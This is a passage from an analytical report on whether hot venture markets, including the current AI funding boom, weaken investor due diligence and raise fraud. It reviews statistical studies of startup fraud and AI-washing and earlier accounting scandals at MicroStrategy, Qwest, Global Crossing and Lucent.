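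The comparison between sectors avoids most of this difficulty, since investors closing deals in the same month had the same access to video. It would still be misleading if investors in hot sectors, such as software, started using video more readily than others. Fu and Taylor's strictest test therefore compares deals in the same industry and month. Its estimate, the 34% in the table, is the largest but also one of the less certain.

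### Were investors making a mistake?

Fu and Taylor did not find that deals with less meeting time had worse returns on average. In 11 of 15 tests, there was no clear relation between meeting time and the average return, measured as the rise in the startup's valuation from one funding round to the next. In the other four, deals with less meeting time did better. If investors were simply carried away, the deals they checked least should have done worse.

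However, outcomes varied more when less meeting time was recorded, as one would expect if investors had known less about what they were buying. Fu and Taylor found that the standard deviation of the rise in valuation per dollar invested (on a log scale) fell from 130% to 125% when recorded meeting time was one standard deviation higher. The effect looks small partly because so much else happens to a startup between rounds. It was larger among the deals with recorded meetings, but fewer than 250 of those had the necessary valuations.

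This pattern fits investors who knowingly accept more risk in exchange for speed. It is weaker evidence against deception, because the return depends on what the next investor paid. If a company invented its revenue and the next fund also believed it, the first fund's investment would count as a success. Companies that never raised money again mostly drop out of the main results. Fu and Taylor found similar results when they counted such companies as worthless, but that test covered only deals made before 2020. The deals of 2021, which matter most here, had little time to fail before the data ended.

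Even if investors made no mistake, they may have checked less than would be best for society. Fu and Taylor estimate, very roughly, that doubling the hours of diligence would create extra value equal to 6% of the money invested. On a $3 million deal, that is $180,000 for 118 more hours, or about $1,500 an hour. A fund might reasonably skip the extra checking if it could lose the deal to a faster rival. But it matters little to society which fund gets the deal, so the checking could still be worthwhile.

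A wide spread of outcomes also matters more to outsiders, such as an engineer paid in one company's stock, than to a fund with 50 companies, whose good and bad surprises can cancel out.

### Slower spending since 2021

Investors may have become more careful since then. *VCs Are Spending More Time on Diligence Not Less* (Walker, 2025) covers more than 2,000 US venture funds administered by Carta, Walker's employer. In normal times, the median fund invests about 20% of its capital a year. Funds that started in 2020 and 2021 had invested 60% after two years. Later funds invested more slowly, even those that started in 2025, in the middle of the AI boom.

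These figures measure how fast funds spend, not how they check companies. A fund may spend slowly because it finds few companies it likes, or because it is saving money for those it already owns. Still, slower spending probably leaves more time for each deal. A fund that invests 20% of its capital a year instead of 30%, in deals of the same size, makes a third fewer deals. If its staff stayed the same, Fu and Taylor's estimate for busy investors would imply about 15% more meeting time per deal. This guess combines two unrelated datasets, but it suggests the slowdown could have reversed a good part of the earlier decline.

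Some investors deny that diligence declined much. In *No, VCs Don't "Skip" Diligence*, a blog post written during an earlier market downturn, Neumann calls it a myth that funds skip diligence in hot markets. He says that when a deal is urgent, partners, associates and analysts work on it together and finish sooner. Fu and Taylor's main measure would miss this extra effort because it counts only the longest visit when several colleagues go on the same day, so five people who each spent two hours at a startup would count for less than one person who spent three.

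Neumann is an investor defending the profession and offers no data. Neumann also concedes that a firm in a hurry will research only what it needs to feel convinced about a startup. Technical diligence, Neumann adds, now matters less to many investors in the earliest rounds, except for companies built on difficult new science or engineering. If so, claims about what an ordinary AI product can do may be among the first that a hurried investor leaves unchecked.

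Hours spent on diligence may also become a worse measure of how much investors check as they use more AI themselves. Hellmann, Gansäuer and colleagues (2026) interviewed people in the industry for *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Venture Capital* and found that AI tools speed up both the search for deals and due diligence. An investor who now reads a thousand contracts in an afternoon spends fewer hours than one who used to read fifty in a week, but has not checked less.

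### The largest AI rounds

Even if the typical fund is careful, most of the money could still go into deals that nobody examined closely. Walker's median gives a $20 million fund the same weight as a $10 billion fund, but most US venture money now goes into rounds of $100 million or more, which the median fund is far too small to lead.

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of diligence for the AI deals of 2026. Fu and Taylor's sample ends two months after the release of ChatGPT, and they sort companies into seven broad industries, none of which is AI. Half of the deals with recorded meetings were for $3 million or less. Their method of identifying a hot market would also fail in 2026, because it is based on the number of deals, which has fallen even as funding has risen sharply.

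Their data give some reason to doubt that investors who write bigger cheques spend more time with companies. Asset managers, a group that includes T. Rowe Price and Tiger Global, had a median deal size of $56 million. They averaged half an hour of recorded meetings per deal, including deals with no recorded meetings, compared with 1.7 hours for ordinary venture funds. Investors in California, where many AI companies are based, averaged 0.35 hours, compared with 2.2 in New York. However, a large company has more accounts and contracts to read, so its investors may rely less on meetings.

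### Companies without products

Many AI companies now raise large sums to do research before they have anything to sell. People in the industry call them neolabs. The venture firm Leonis Capital counted 119 of them, which had raised $94.3 billion since 2024, according to a Chinese translation of its report, 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026). Most had no revenue yet. Etzioni's *The Virgin Unicorns* lists only companies with no product on general sale, which had raised about $30 billion and had a combined valuation of about $127 billion.

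One of the youngest is Flapping Airplanes, which wants to train AI with less data and computing power. Its co-founder Ben Spector, a Stanford doctoral student, approached investors in the autumn of 2025 without a traditional pitch deck, an idea for a hit product or a near-term plan to make money, according to a Wall Street Journal report reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2026). Venture firms competed to back the company anyway. In October 2026, it raised $1 billion at a $6 billion valuation, four times its value in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*).

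David Silver, a well-known former Google DeepMind scientist, raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, also without a product or revenue. A Forbes report, translated in 虎嗅网's *分批次融资模式让AI初创公司估值虚高，员工期权价值受损* (2026), describes a half-hour video call in which Silver pitched the company to one venture firm with no slides or written memo. An investor on the call said the firm left with more questions than answers and was not convinced. Other funds supplied the money. One doubtful firm cannot stop a round, because the company needs only the investors who believe in it most.

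Even without a pitch deck, investors could have examined the founders and their idea, which were the main things to check because there were no customers to call and no sales to audit. Venture investors usually choose companies on this basis. In the survey by Gompers and colleagues, 47% of firms called the management team the most important factor in selecting an investment, and 31% of early-stage investors said they did not forecast cash flows. Silver had worked at Google for over a decade, and any investor could have asked former colleagues about that work. A strong record makes a new idea more likely to succeed, but it can't show that the idea works.

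Some companies split a funding round into tranches, which lets early investors buy at a lower price while the company announces the higher valuation. Prices in these rounds reveal little about what investors learned. Ineffable Intelligence first raised $11 million at a valuation of about $55 million before the new money. About a month later, it raised $1.1 billion at $4 billion, so the later investors paid more than 70 times as much per share. The research can hardly have advanced that much in a month. Gimlet Labs raised $300 million in three tranches at about 16 times its previous valuation, according to The Information's *Gimlet's Three-Tranche Deal Reveals AI Funding Frenzy*.

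Leonis compares neolabs with biotechnology companies, which also need years of funding before they can sell anything. Investors can reprice a biotech company after each clinical trial, but neolabs have no such milestones. Leonis found that strong demand for one funding round can itself be used to justify a higher price in the next. Investors then rely on one another's enthusiasm, which resembles the "proxy due diligence" that Aran and Packin describe. According to the Forbes report, some late investors also count on reselling their shares at a profit even if the company's prospects are unclear. They need to know what the next buyer will believe, and they can find that out without examining the research.

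Investors reply that this kind of bet has worked before. Radical Ventures' *The Rise of the NeoLab* (2026) points to Anthropic and Cohere, which were founded by researchers from leading AI labs and doubted by outsiders for years. An investor who insisted on seeing revenue first would have missed Anthropic's early rounds. But Radical chose its examples from companies that succeeded, and it has money at stake. It led a $1.2 billion first round for Discovery Loop, former Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's new company, according to the news aggregator AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

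A company that has sold nothing has made few claims about revenue or customers that could be false. It makes more of them once it starts to report sales and benchmark results. By then its early investors own shares bought at a high price, and if they check those reports and find a problem, they lower the value of their own stake.

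## Statistical studies of fraud and exaggeration in hot markets

Shorter meetings do harm only if more false claims get past investors. Researchers have looked for signs of this in fraud records, which contain only detected fraud, meaning fraud that has led to a lawsuit, a charge or a public allegation. The share of companies with detected fraud is the share that cheat multiplied by the share of cheats that get caught. If 4% of companies face fraud suits, then 4% may have cheated and all were caught, or 20% cheated and a fifth were caught. A boom can change both shares, so researchers have to separate them before concluding anything about due diligence.

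### Companies that went public around the dot-com boom

Wang, Winton and Yu (2010), in *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions*, tested Povel and colleagues' model on US companies going public. Their sample covers both the dot-com boom and the crash, running from 1995 to 2005 according to the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* (2013). They measured how optimistic investors were about each company's industry. This is safer than measuring optimism about the company itself, because false accounts make investors more optimistic about the company that published them.

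To allow for undetected fraud, the researchers used a bivariate probit model, which jointly estimates the probability that a company commits fraud and the probability that a fraud is detected. The data include only detected frauds, so the method needs some factors that affect one probability but not the other. A sudden fall in the share price, for example, gives shareholders a reason to sue but cannot have caused a fraud that began a year earlier. If researchers choose these factors badly, better detection can appear as more fraud in the estimates.

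Companies were more likely to commit fraud when investors were more optimistic about their industry, but less likely when investors were extremely optimistic, as the theory predicts. Winton told the Carlson School that many companies in the late 1990s went public without revenue, and often without a business plan, and had no reason to falsify their accounts. He called this evidence anecdotal. Such companies also had little in their accounts to falsify, whether or not their founders were honest about other things.

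Wang and colleagues found that optimism affected fraud through both investors' monitoring of companies and executives' short-term pay. An executive whose pay depends on this year's share price gains more from lying when investors will pay more for good news. Some of the extra fraud in good times may therefore have little to do with due diligence.

In an earlier version of the paper, which covered offerings from 1995 to 2002, Wang, Winton and Yu (2008) found that companies with venture investors were less likely to commit fraud when optimism was low, but more likely to when it was high. They concluded that venture investors monitor mainly to earn good returns, so they monitor less when prospects look good. Underwriters seemed more concerned with preventing fraud itself, to protect their reputations. Their legal liability may contribute to this difference. Backing from a well-known venture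 fund may therefore be more reassuring in a slump than in a boom.

### 614 startups accused of fraud

Most AI companies are still private, and the best evidence on private companies comes from Dyck, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Venture Fraud*. They searched regulators' announcements, court records and news reports, and found 614 US venture-backed startups founded since 2000 that had been accused of fraud, nearly all in legal cases. The median company had raised $47 million by the time it was accused. Most cases involved false financial information, but 24% of SEC cases and 22% of the successful, settled or continuing cases from general court records involved the product.

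The 614 include 102 dismissed suits and unproven news allegations. Dyck and colleagues kept these because courts often dismiss suits for procedural reasons. For example, a judge sent one investor's suit to arbitration without considering whether the claim was true. Including such cases means missing fewer frauds but counting more innocent companies. Even a settlement does not prove fraud, because some companies pay just to end a suit.

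Among startups that had raised at least $10 million, 1.85% had faced an accusation. The share committing a fraud that later came to light rose from 0.11% in 2003 to 0.67% in 2021. Over the same period, the rate fell among companies owned by private equity funds and fell or stayed flat among listed companies. Dyck and colleagues conclude that stricter enforcement is unlikely to explain the rise among startups.

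Cryptocurrency may explain some of it, however. In the data used to predict fraud, crypto and blockchain companies account for 2% of the yearly observations but 23% of the frauds. The SEC paid these companies special attention, so their high rate could reflect more fraud, more enforcement or both.

Dyck and colleagues also compared venture-backed companies with others just after they went public, when all of them face similar scrutiny. Among the venture-backed companies, 8.6% faced a class action that was not later dismissed and concerned a period starting within two years of going public, compared with 3.4% of the others. After adjusting for industry, year, size and growth, the gap was 4.4 percentage points, or 54% of the average rate. But shareholders usually sue after a share price falls, and young technology companies have volatile prices, so some of the gap could come from lawsuits that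 followed bad luck rather than fraud.

The adjusted gap between venture-backed and other companies was 4.5 points for those that went public before 2013 and 4.3 points for those that went public later, so there is little reason to think that venture-backed companies have become worse relative to others. Dyck and colleagues say the gap comes mainly from the later group because it is statistically clear only there, but the earlier estimate is less certain because it rests on fewer companies. A separate check is supposed to count only settlements of at least $3 million, but its results are identical to the main ones. This is probably a copying error, since leaving out small settlements should have reduced the number of cases.

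### Hot markets and later fraud

Dyck and colleagues studied about 63,600 startups that first raised venture money between 2000 and 2021. They measured how hot each startup's sector was in the year it first raised money by the average ratio of valuation to money raised in early deals. When this ratio was one standard deviation (0.66) higher, startups were 27% more likely to face a fraud accusation later. Since only 0.91% of all startups ever faced one, this is an increase to about 1.15%, or one more accused startup for every 410.

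The 27% estimate is quite uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 54%. The data also contain much less information about market conditions than a sample of 63,600 startups might suggest, because the measure of heat varies only across seven broad sectors and 22 years. The interval may even be too narrow if the paper's margins of error treat those seven sectors as the independent groups, as its notes suggest.

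A simple comparison also can't show that hot markets cause fraud, because valuations may be high when a sector has excellent prospects, and those prospects could themselves affect fraud. Dyck and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that changes how hot the market is but should have no other connection to fraud. Their instrument is the amount of money that buyout funds, which mostly buy mature companies, raised in the previous three years. They divided this money among sectors according to the companies the funds owned.

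Pension funds and endowments often decide how much to put into private investments as a whole, so venture funds tend to receive more money when buyout funds do. The reasons for those decisions should have nothing to do with how honest startup founders are. Dyck and colleagues first used buyout fundraising to predict each sector's valuation ratio, and an extra $60 billion predicted an increase of about one standard deviation. They then tested whether startups faced more accusations when the predicted ratio was higher. They estimated that the share of startups facing accusations rose by 139%, from 0.91% to about 2.2%.

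There are several possible reasons why the second estimate is five times the first:

- The valuation ratio is a crude measure of heat. Random errors in it would push the simple estimate towards zero, and a good instrument corrects for this.
- Some high valuations reflect good prospects, and companies that are doing well have less reason to lie. The instrument is meant to isolate the valuations that are high because investors have too much money.
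- The instrument measures the effect on startups that get funding only because money is plentiful. These may be weaker companies with more to hide.
- The instrument may be flawed. Buyout funds sometimes buy startups, and new owners can discover fraud when they go through the books. More buyout money in a sector could then lead to more detection, and the 139% would be too high.

Chance could also explain much of the gap, since the larger estimate has a confidence interval of 18% to 260%. A 40% increase, for example, is compatible with both results. Dyck and colleagues show that the instrument strongly predicts valuations, but this does not rule out the last possibility in the list. The 27% estimate is safer to quote, and the instrument mainly adds some support for the direction of the effect.

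The result also depends somewhat on definitions. The November 2025 draft of *Venture Fraud* used 550 cases and 42 industry groups, and did not use an instrumental variable. It reports an increase of 24% in the introduction but 18% in the main text. Neither version reports this test with crypto companies excluded, although the 2026 version repeats other tests without them. A crypto boom followed by a crackdown on crypto would produce the same pattern even if investors had checked every company as carefully as before.

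Even if hot markets cause fraud, weaker due diligence is only one possible explanation. Easy money may attract dishonest founders, and a high valuation puts pressure on founders to show fast growth. Dyck and colleagues' estimate hardly changed when they adjusted for the startup's first valuation, so valuation pressure probably doesn't fully explain the result. They also found that over the next five years, startups from hotter markets more often had founder-controlled boards and had more investors. When they used the instrument, only the increase in the number of investors remained statistically clear.

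Fu and Taylor's phone data show fewer meeting hours in hot sectors, which fits the idea that investors check less and miss more fraud. But nobody seems to have measured both diligence and later fraud in the same deals, so the link between less diligence and more fraud is still an inference.

Market-wide figures are less helpful. Dyck and colleagues report that venture valuations track the fraud rate with a lag of two to three years. Read literally, fraud rose first and valuations followed, the opposite of what we would expect if hot markets cause fraud. They may have meant the reverse. Either way, both series rose after the financial crisis, as did many other things, so a lag of a few years is weak evidence that one caused the other.

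### Does fraud fall in the hottest markets?

The result of Dyck and colleagues is compatible with the hump that Wang and colleagues found. Dyck and colleagues fitted a straight line, which would show fraud rising with heat on average even if fraud fell in the hottest sectors. They also measured heat when a startup first raised money, whereas Wang and colleagues measured optimism when a company went public.

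A startup that raises its first money in an extremely hot market may not need to lie. Two years later, it may have to show revenue to justify its valuation, and by then its investors may be harder to please. Such a market could therefore reduce fraud at first and increase it later. If so, neolabs will be most tempted to lie when investors begin to expect sales.

Because the startup data cover companies founded since 2000, they also exclude the extreme optimism of the late 1990s. The closest recent equivalent is 2021, when the number of new frauds in the data jumped. That jump is weaker evidence against the hump than it appears, because Dyck and colleagues assumed that the fraud in each class action began in the year the company went public. More companies went public in 2021 than in any other year they studied, so this assumption alone would produce some of the jump. A better test would leave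 out the class actions and allow the effect of market heat to change direction at high levels.

### Founder control and the number of investors

Dyck and colleagues also followed about 79,000 startups year by year to see which ones began a fraud. Founder control, meaning a board on which founders and executives outvote investors, raised the yearly chance of beginning a fraud by 0.059 percentage points, or about six more frauds a year for every 10,000 startups. That increase is 88% of the average yearly chance, which is 0.067%.

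The 88% comes from the full set of cases, and the estimate is smaller in every narrower set below.

| Cases included | Increase with founder control, relative to the average rate |
|---|---|
| All cases | 88% |
| Without crypto and blockchain companies | 75% |
| Without dismissed suits and news allegations | 70% |
| Without class actions | 47% |
| Only class actions against venture-backed companies that had just gone public | 42% |

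The last figure may be the most informative, because newly public companies all face close scrutiny. The figures all run in the same direction, but their size depends heavily on which accusations count as fraud.

Founder control may not cause fraud, since a founder who already plans to deceive investors has good reason to insist on a friendly board. Dyck and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing years within the same company, and founder control still predicted when the fraud began. The result doesn't merely reflect that frauds tend to start late in a company's life, because founders usually lose board seats as a company grows.

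One additional investor was also associated with an 8.4% higher fraud rate, as was a 10-percentage-point increase in the share of investors other than independent venture firms (such as angels, mutual funds and hedge funds). A 10-percentage-point increase in investors' total ownership was associated with a 22% lower rate. These results fit the argument that investors free-ride on one another's due diligence.

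However, the evidence on the number of investors is weaker than it looks. Dyck and colleagues' estimate more than tripled when they compared years within the same company, but their data on a company stop in the year its fraud begins. A company nearly always has more investors in its last recorded year than in its first, so this comparison would link having more investors to fraud even if the number of investors had no effect.

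Board control, ownership and the other governance measures together predicted fraud 5.6 times as well as the founders' education, age, sex and experience, but they explained only 0.016% of the variation. Such low figures are normal for rare events. A fund could still use founder control as a reason to check more carefully, but not as a way to identify frauds, because the great majority of founder-controlled startups are never accused of fraud.

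### Fraud that never comes to light

A company's valuation is one of the strongest predictors of detected fraud. When valuation doubles, the yearly rate of detected fraud rises by about 0.13 percentage points, an increase almost twice the average rate. Dyck and colleagues think that high valuations put founders under pressure, but they acknowledge that large companies are also more visible and more worthwhile to sue. The data cannot fully separate these explanations, and they cannot be used to count the small startups that lie to their investors, fail and disappear without a lawsuit.

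Dyck and colleagues also argue that secrecy encourages fraud, because startups with missing information had higher fraud rates. For valuations, their estimates suggest otherwise. They compare startups of unknown valuation with a startup worth $1 million. By the same estimates, startups of unknown valuation have the same fraud rate as one worth about $9.5 million, well below the average known valuation of $23 million. They therefore have less detected fraud than the average startup with a known valuation, perhaps because they are small or because their fraud goes undetected.

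Researchers have tried to estimate how much fraud goes undetected by studying occasions when detection suddenly improved. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) uses the 2002 collapse of the audit firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to change auditors and drew unusual scrutiny to their accounts. It estimates that only about a third of frauds at large US listed companies are detected in normal times. The figure may not hold for startups, which disclose much less and have no publicly traded shares whose price could collapse.

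*Who cooks the books in China, and does it pay?* studies fraud without waiting for it to be detected, by comparing the accounts that 467 private Chinese technology companies sent to two government agencies at the same time. More than half reported materially different profits to each, in the direction that suited them. Companies with venture backing were 19% more likely to do this. Companies that cheated also had considerably better odds of winning an innovation grant.

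This does not mean that half of US startups cheat, because Chinese companies dealing with officials may behave differently from American founders dealing with investors. But it shows that detected fraud can be far below the total. In the US data, fewer than 2% of the larger startups had ever faced an accusation. The result is also consistent with Dyck and colleagues' conclusion that venture backing does not guarantee honest accounts.

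Detected fraud measures the percentage change in actual fraud correctly only if the same share always comes to light. That share may fall during a boom, because investors have few losses to sue over while valuations rise, and cheats may be harder to catch, as Sun and colleagues assume. Detected fraud could then understate any increase in fraud during the boom, and could rise after a crash even if actual fraud has fallen. Comparing sectors in the same year removes some of this problem, but not if the hottest sectors also crash hardest.

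### What happens after an accusation

Punishment could discourage fraud even when investors check little. Dyck and colleagues tested this by matching each accused founder with a never-accused founder in the same sector who had founded the same number of companies and spent the same time at their current company. Over the six years after the first charge, the accused founders started 0.017 more new venture-backed companies per person than their matches, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

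Dyck and colleagues conclude that the venture market does not punish fraudulent founders. Their results make it unlikely that accused founders start far fewer new companies on average than matched founders, but they do not show that funds ignore proven fraud. Courts dismissed the cases against some of the accused founders, and funds may reasonably overlook a weak accusation. An accused founder may also have lost their job and be free to start a company, while the matched founder is still running one. Accused founders could therefore face a real penalty and still start as many companies as matched founders. The study does not compare how much money the founders raised or on what terms.

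Venture firms do seem to suffer when fraud is exposed at companies they backed. Tian, Udell and Yu (2015), in *Disciplining Delegated Monitors*, studied venture firms whose companies went public between 1995 and 2005 and were later sued over false accounts. After the fraud came to light, these firms raised less money from their own investors. They joined smaller groups of funds, with less reputable partners, and worked with lower-ranked underwriters. They took fewer of their companies public and sold more to other companies.

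The damage was greatest for firms that had invested early and led the funding, and mostly negligible for those that had sold their stakes long before the fraud. This supports the view that the damage was a market penalty for poor monitoring, though some of it could still come from the money the firms lost or a general decline in their skill. The study also covers only companies that went public, where fraud is easier to see.

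Tian and colleagues found that venture firms suffered less for missing a fraud when business conditions made fraud more common. This would weaken a firm's reason to check companies' claims during a boom, because its own investors are more forgiving of a mistake that many other firms also made.

### Internet names, blockchain plans and AI talk

Many exaggerations are too vague to sue over, so they don't appear in fraud cases. Share prices offer another way to study them, because they show how much investors will pay for a fashionable label. In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau studied 95 companies that changed to internet-related names in 1998 and 1999. Over the ten days around the announcement, their shares rose about 74% more than would normally be expected. Companies that did little business on the internet gained about as much as those that did a lot.

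A name change can reflect a real change, such as a new strategy, so some increase in the share price would be reasonable. It is harder to explain why the amount of internet business a company did made so little difference. The study found no sign that the gains faded in the following months, but those months came before the crash of 2000. Many of the companies were also small, and a few eager buyers can move a small company's share price a long way.

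A similar episode occurred with blockchain in December 2017, when the drinks company Long Island Iced Tea announced that it would become Long Blockchain and its share price nearly tripled in a day. *Riding the Blockchain Mania* (Cheng, De Franco and colleagues, 2019) studied a wider group of listed companies and found that shares rose when companies first announced vague blockchain plans, then lost much of the gain within about a month. Investors could see how little these announcements contained. The main problem was that they did not use this information, or hoped to sell to someone else before the price fell.

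The most detailed evidence on AI comes from China. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) followed listed non-financial companies from 2018 to mid-2025. They measured AI talk by counting AI terms in financial reports and multiplying the count by an exaggeration score that an AI model gave the company's investor slides. They measured AI action by combining data on patents, AI assets in the accounts and the pay of key technical staff. Companies that talked more about AI did not later invest significantly more in it. The gap between talk and action was larger at companies that had trouble raising money.

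Share prices rose by more than expected in the three to six months after exaggerated AI talk, then did worse than expected between six and twelve months. Long-horizon institutions, such as social security funds and larger mutual funds, reduced their holdings in companies that talked about AI more than they acted on it. Wen and Guo believe that visiting the companies helped these institutions distinguish talk from action. They also say that short-horizon institutions buy such shares to follow the trend, but they base this on earlier research.

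These results fit the idea that investors who check can recognise exaggeration, but the measurements are doubtful. A company that makes good use of AI bought from a supplier may have no AI patents and few AI specialists, so it would look as if it only talked about AI. Poor measures also make any real link between talk and action harder to find. Long-horizon funds may have sold simply because the price had risen. The timing is also unclear. Wen and Guo report that analysts' downgrades and selling by small investors led prices to fall within 180 days of earnings announcements, but their other result implies that prices should still have been high then.

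A companion paper, *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (Wen and Guo, 2026), gives further reason for caution. It uses 88,412 quarterly observations of Chinese companies and classes an observation as suspicious if the company is in the top 25% of its industry for AI talk and the bottom 25% for AI investment. If talk and investment were unrelated, about 6% of observations would qualify, and the maximum possible is about 25%. The paper reports 21,847, or 24.7%. This would mean that almost every company that talked a lot about AI was among those investing least, which is hard to believe and does not match the weak relation in the first study.

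The same paper cites estimates by other researchers that companies' talk and actions diverge noticeably in 10.8% of company-quarters in the United States and 12–15% in China. These percentages depend on the threshold the researchers chose, so they are not counts of false claims. The paper also cites research that found companies inflating their AI claims just before they issue shares. Investors have the most reason to check claims then, because the company is asking for their money.

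Investors in listed companies can sell when they find an exaggeration, which pushes the price down and warns others. In a private funding round, a fund that finds one can only decline to invest, and unless it explains why, the next fund learns nothing from its work.

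## Accounting scandals and false claims in earlier technology booms

Unlike fraud statistics, individual cases can often show how a false claim got past the people whose job was to check it. The boom of the late 1990s is unusually well documented because US authorities investigated many of its largest technology companies after the crash. Most of these companies settled without admitting the SEC's allegations, so many of the details come from the SEC's account, which no court tested.

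### MicroStrategy: sales booked too early

MicroStrategy, which sold software for analysing large databases, reported revenue of $205.3 million for 1999, up 93% on the year before, and a profit of $12.6 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of MicroStrategy, Inc* (2000) gives the corrected figures as revenue of $151.3 million and a loss of $33.7 million. The business was real, and even its corrected revenue grew by 58%, but it lost money every year from 1997 to 1999. When the company went public in 1998, it reported a small profit for 1997. That figure was wrong, even though buyers of the shares had a registration statement, audited accounts and underwriters to rely on.

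Most of MicroStrategy's error was in the timing of its revenue. When a customer buys software together with the work of adapting it, the seller usually has to spread the revenue over the period of the work. MicroStrategy booked the revenue from such contracts at once, as if it had sold a finished product. It also delayed signing contracts that customers had already signed. After a quarter ended, the company decided what results it wanted, then signed the contracts and dated them to fit. It signed a contract with the technology company NCR in the early hours of October 1, 1999, and booked $17.5 million from it in the quarter that had ended at midnight. Without that contract, reported revenue would have fallen from $45.6 million to about $37 million instead of rising to $54.6 million.

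MicroStrategy's auditor was PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), where Warren Martin had been the partner in charge of the account since 1996. The SEC's *In the Matter of Warren Martin, CPA* (2003) blames Martin for relying almost entirely on what managers said the contracts meant. Whether MicroStrategy could book a sale at once depended largely on what the customer needed the software to do. Martin's files contained only one attempt to confirm a contract with a customer, and it did not cover the customer's needs for the software. One of PwC's own accounting specialists had warned Martin about several of the deals.

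In February 2000, *Forbes* published an article questioning the timing of MicroStrategy's sales, and the company's controller faxed it to Martin. Martin had audited the company for years and, unlike the magazine, had a right to see every contract. Martin asked for the final NCR contract but approved the accounts without receiving it. Four weeks after the article, MicroStrategy announced that it would correct its results, and its shares fell from $260 to $86 in a day.

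### Qwest and Global Crossing: swaps of network capacity

Qwest and Global Crossing built fibre-optic networks and sold other carriers long-term rights to use part of them. By 1999 the industry had built far too much capacity, and prices were falling fast. Carriers increasingly agreed to buy capacity only if the seller bought a similar amount from them.

Suppose two carriers each have ordinary revenue of $1 billion a quarter. On the last day of the quarter, each sells the other the right to use some of its fibre for 20 years, for $100 million. Both pay the same day, so neither gains any cash. Qwest typically booked most of the price of such a sale as revenue immediately, but spread the cost of the capacity it bought over 20 to 25 years. Global Crossing spread the revenue over time in its official accounts, but also published its own measure, "Cash Revenue", which included the full price immediately.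 The table leaves out the cost of the capacity sold and assumes that Qwest booked the whole price immediately.

| Effect on each carrier that quarter | Qwest's method | Global Crossing's method |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | None | None |
| Official revenue | +$100 million | +$1.25 million |
| "Cash Revenue" | Not published | +$100 million |
| Cost of the capacity bought | $1.25 million | $1.25 million |
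| Official profit before tax | +$98.75 million | None |

With Qwest's method, both carriers could report 10% growth even though their ordinary business had not grown. To report another 10% a year later, each would need $1.21 billion in revenue, including $210 million from swaps. Qwest's employees called these one-off sales the company's "heroin", according to the SEC's 2004 complaint. In a real swap in June 2001, Qwest bought $12.1 million of assets from the carrier Velocita and sold it $11.6 million worth. Qwest paid half a million dollars more than it received, but booked $11.5 million in revenue.

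A swap can make sense if each carrier needs a route that the other has. But the SEC alleged that Qwest's salespeople generally bought capacity without consulting the engineers who planned the network. An internal Qwest study later concluded that the company could use or resell only about a third of what it had bought.

Qwest told investors that its growth came from data and internet services. In July 1999, it announced that revenue from these services had doubled in a year. One-off sales of capacity and equipment made up 96% of that revenue, and without them, revenue from these services had fallen by 92%. Qwest had a strong reason to keep its share price up because it was buying the telephone company US West with its own shares, and US West could cancel the deal if the price stayed below $22.

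Arthur Andersen audited Qwest's accounts, but Qwest hid some of the facts the auditors needed. Qwest could book the revenue from a swap immediately only if the customer kept the capacity it had bought, so salespeople kept secret any promise that the customer could exchange it later. One customer revealed such a promise in December 2001, when the auditors wrote to confirm the terms of its deal. Martin hardly ever sent such letters. But Qwest's managers hid from the auditors a dispute over another secret promise, and its accounting staff read aloud to them only parts of a report by outside lawyers. Qwest then published its 2001 accounts with the swap revenue still in them.

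The SEC (2004) alleged that Qwest had fraudulently booked more than $3.8 billion in revenue when it announced a $250 million settlement with the company. Investors had begun to find out in August 2001, when Qwest, under pressure from analysts' questions, published its capacity sales for the first time.

Global Crossing's case is less clear, because the SEC's *In the Matter of Global Crossing Ltd* (2005) found inadequate disclosure, not fraud. The company had published how much capacity it sold to certain customers and how much it committed to spend with them, but not that the sales depended on the purchases. In the second quarter of 2001, these swaps turned its preferred measure of profit from a loss of $43 million into a gain of $472 million.

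Even the official cash figures were misleading. Global Crossing counted the cash it received from swaps as operating cash flow, but counted the cash it paid out in them as investment. It therefore reported $677 million of operating cash flow for the first half of 2001, when the figure without swaps was $213 million.

Global Crossing's lawyers, its auditor and the chair of its audit committee (the directors who oversee the accounts) all helped review what the company told investors, and none objected. Roy Olofson, a finance executive, objected in a letter that reached the company's top lawyer five months before Global Crossing went bankrupt (SEC, 2002). He argued that the company and its auditor, again Arthur Andersen, were inflating the company's own measures of revenue and profit, according to Internet News' *SEC Opens Global Crossing Probe*. The SEC asked for documents about the letter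 only after the bankruptcy.

### Lucent: lending customers the money to buy

In vendor financing, a supplier lends a customer the money to buy its products, as some suppliers of AI companies do now. The supplier records a sale immediately but isn't paid until the customer repays the loan. This is an ordinary business arrangement if the customer can repay, but otherwise the supplier has reported revenue for products it has in effect given away.

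Lucent, a telephone equipment maker, gave the young carrier Winstar a $2 billion credit line in October 1998. Winstar agreed to buy 65% of its equipment and services from Lucent in the first year and 70% after that. If Winstar borrowed $100 million from Lucent and spent it at the 70% rate, $70 million would come back to Lucent as revenue and $30 million would go to other suppliers.

Winstar repaid about $1.2 billion in May 2000, using bank loans and other money it had raised, so other lenders evidently trusted it too. Lucent opened a second credit line the same month. Winstar went bankrupt in April 2001.

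The evidence against Lucent is stronger than in the settled cases, because a bankruptcy judge heard 39 witnesses over a 21-day trial. *In Re Winstar Communications* (U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit, 2009) describes the judge's findings, and Lucent did not dispute the underlying facts. The judge found that Lucent had used Winstar to inflate its own revenue. According to the findings, Lucent threatened to cut off Winstar's funding to make it buy some equipment well before it was needed and some that it never needed.

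Lucent booked other sales too early or improperly. The SEC (2004) alleged that $1.148 billion of its revenue in the 2000 financial year was improper, including a $125 million software sale to Winstar. Salespeople had promised customers credits and other benefits outside the written contracts, and hid the promises from Lucent's accountants. Lucent settled without admitting the allegations, but in December 2000, after an internal review, it had already cut its revenue for a single quarter by $679 million.

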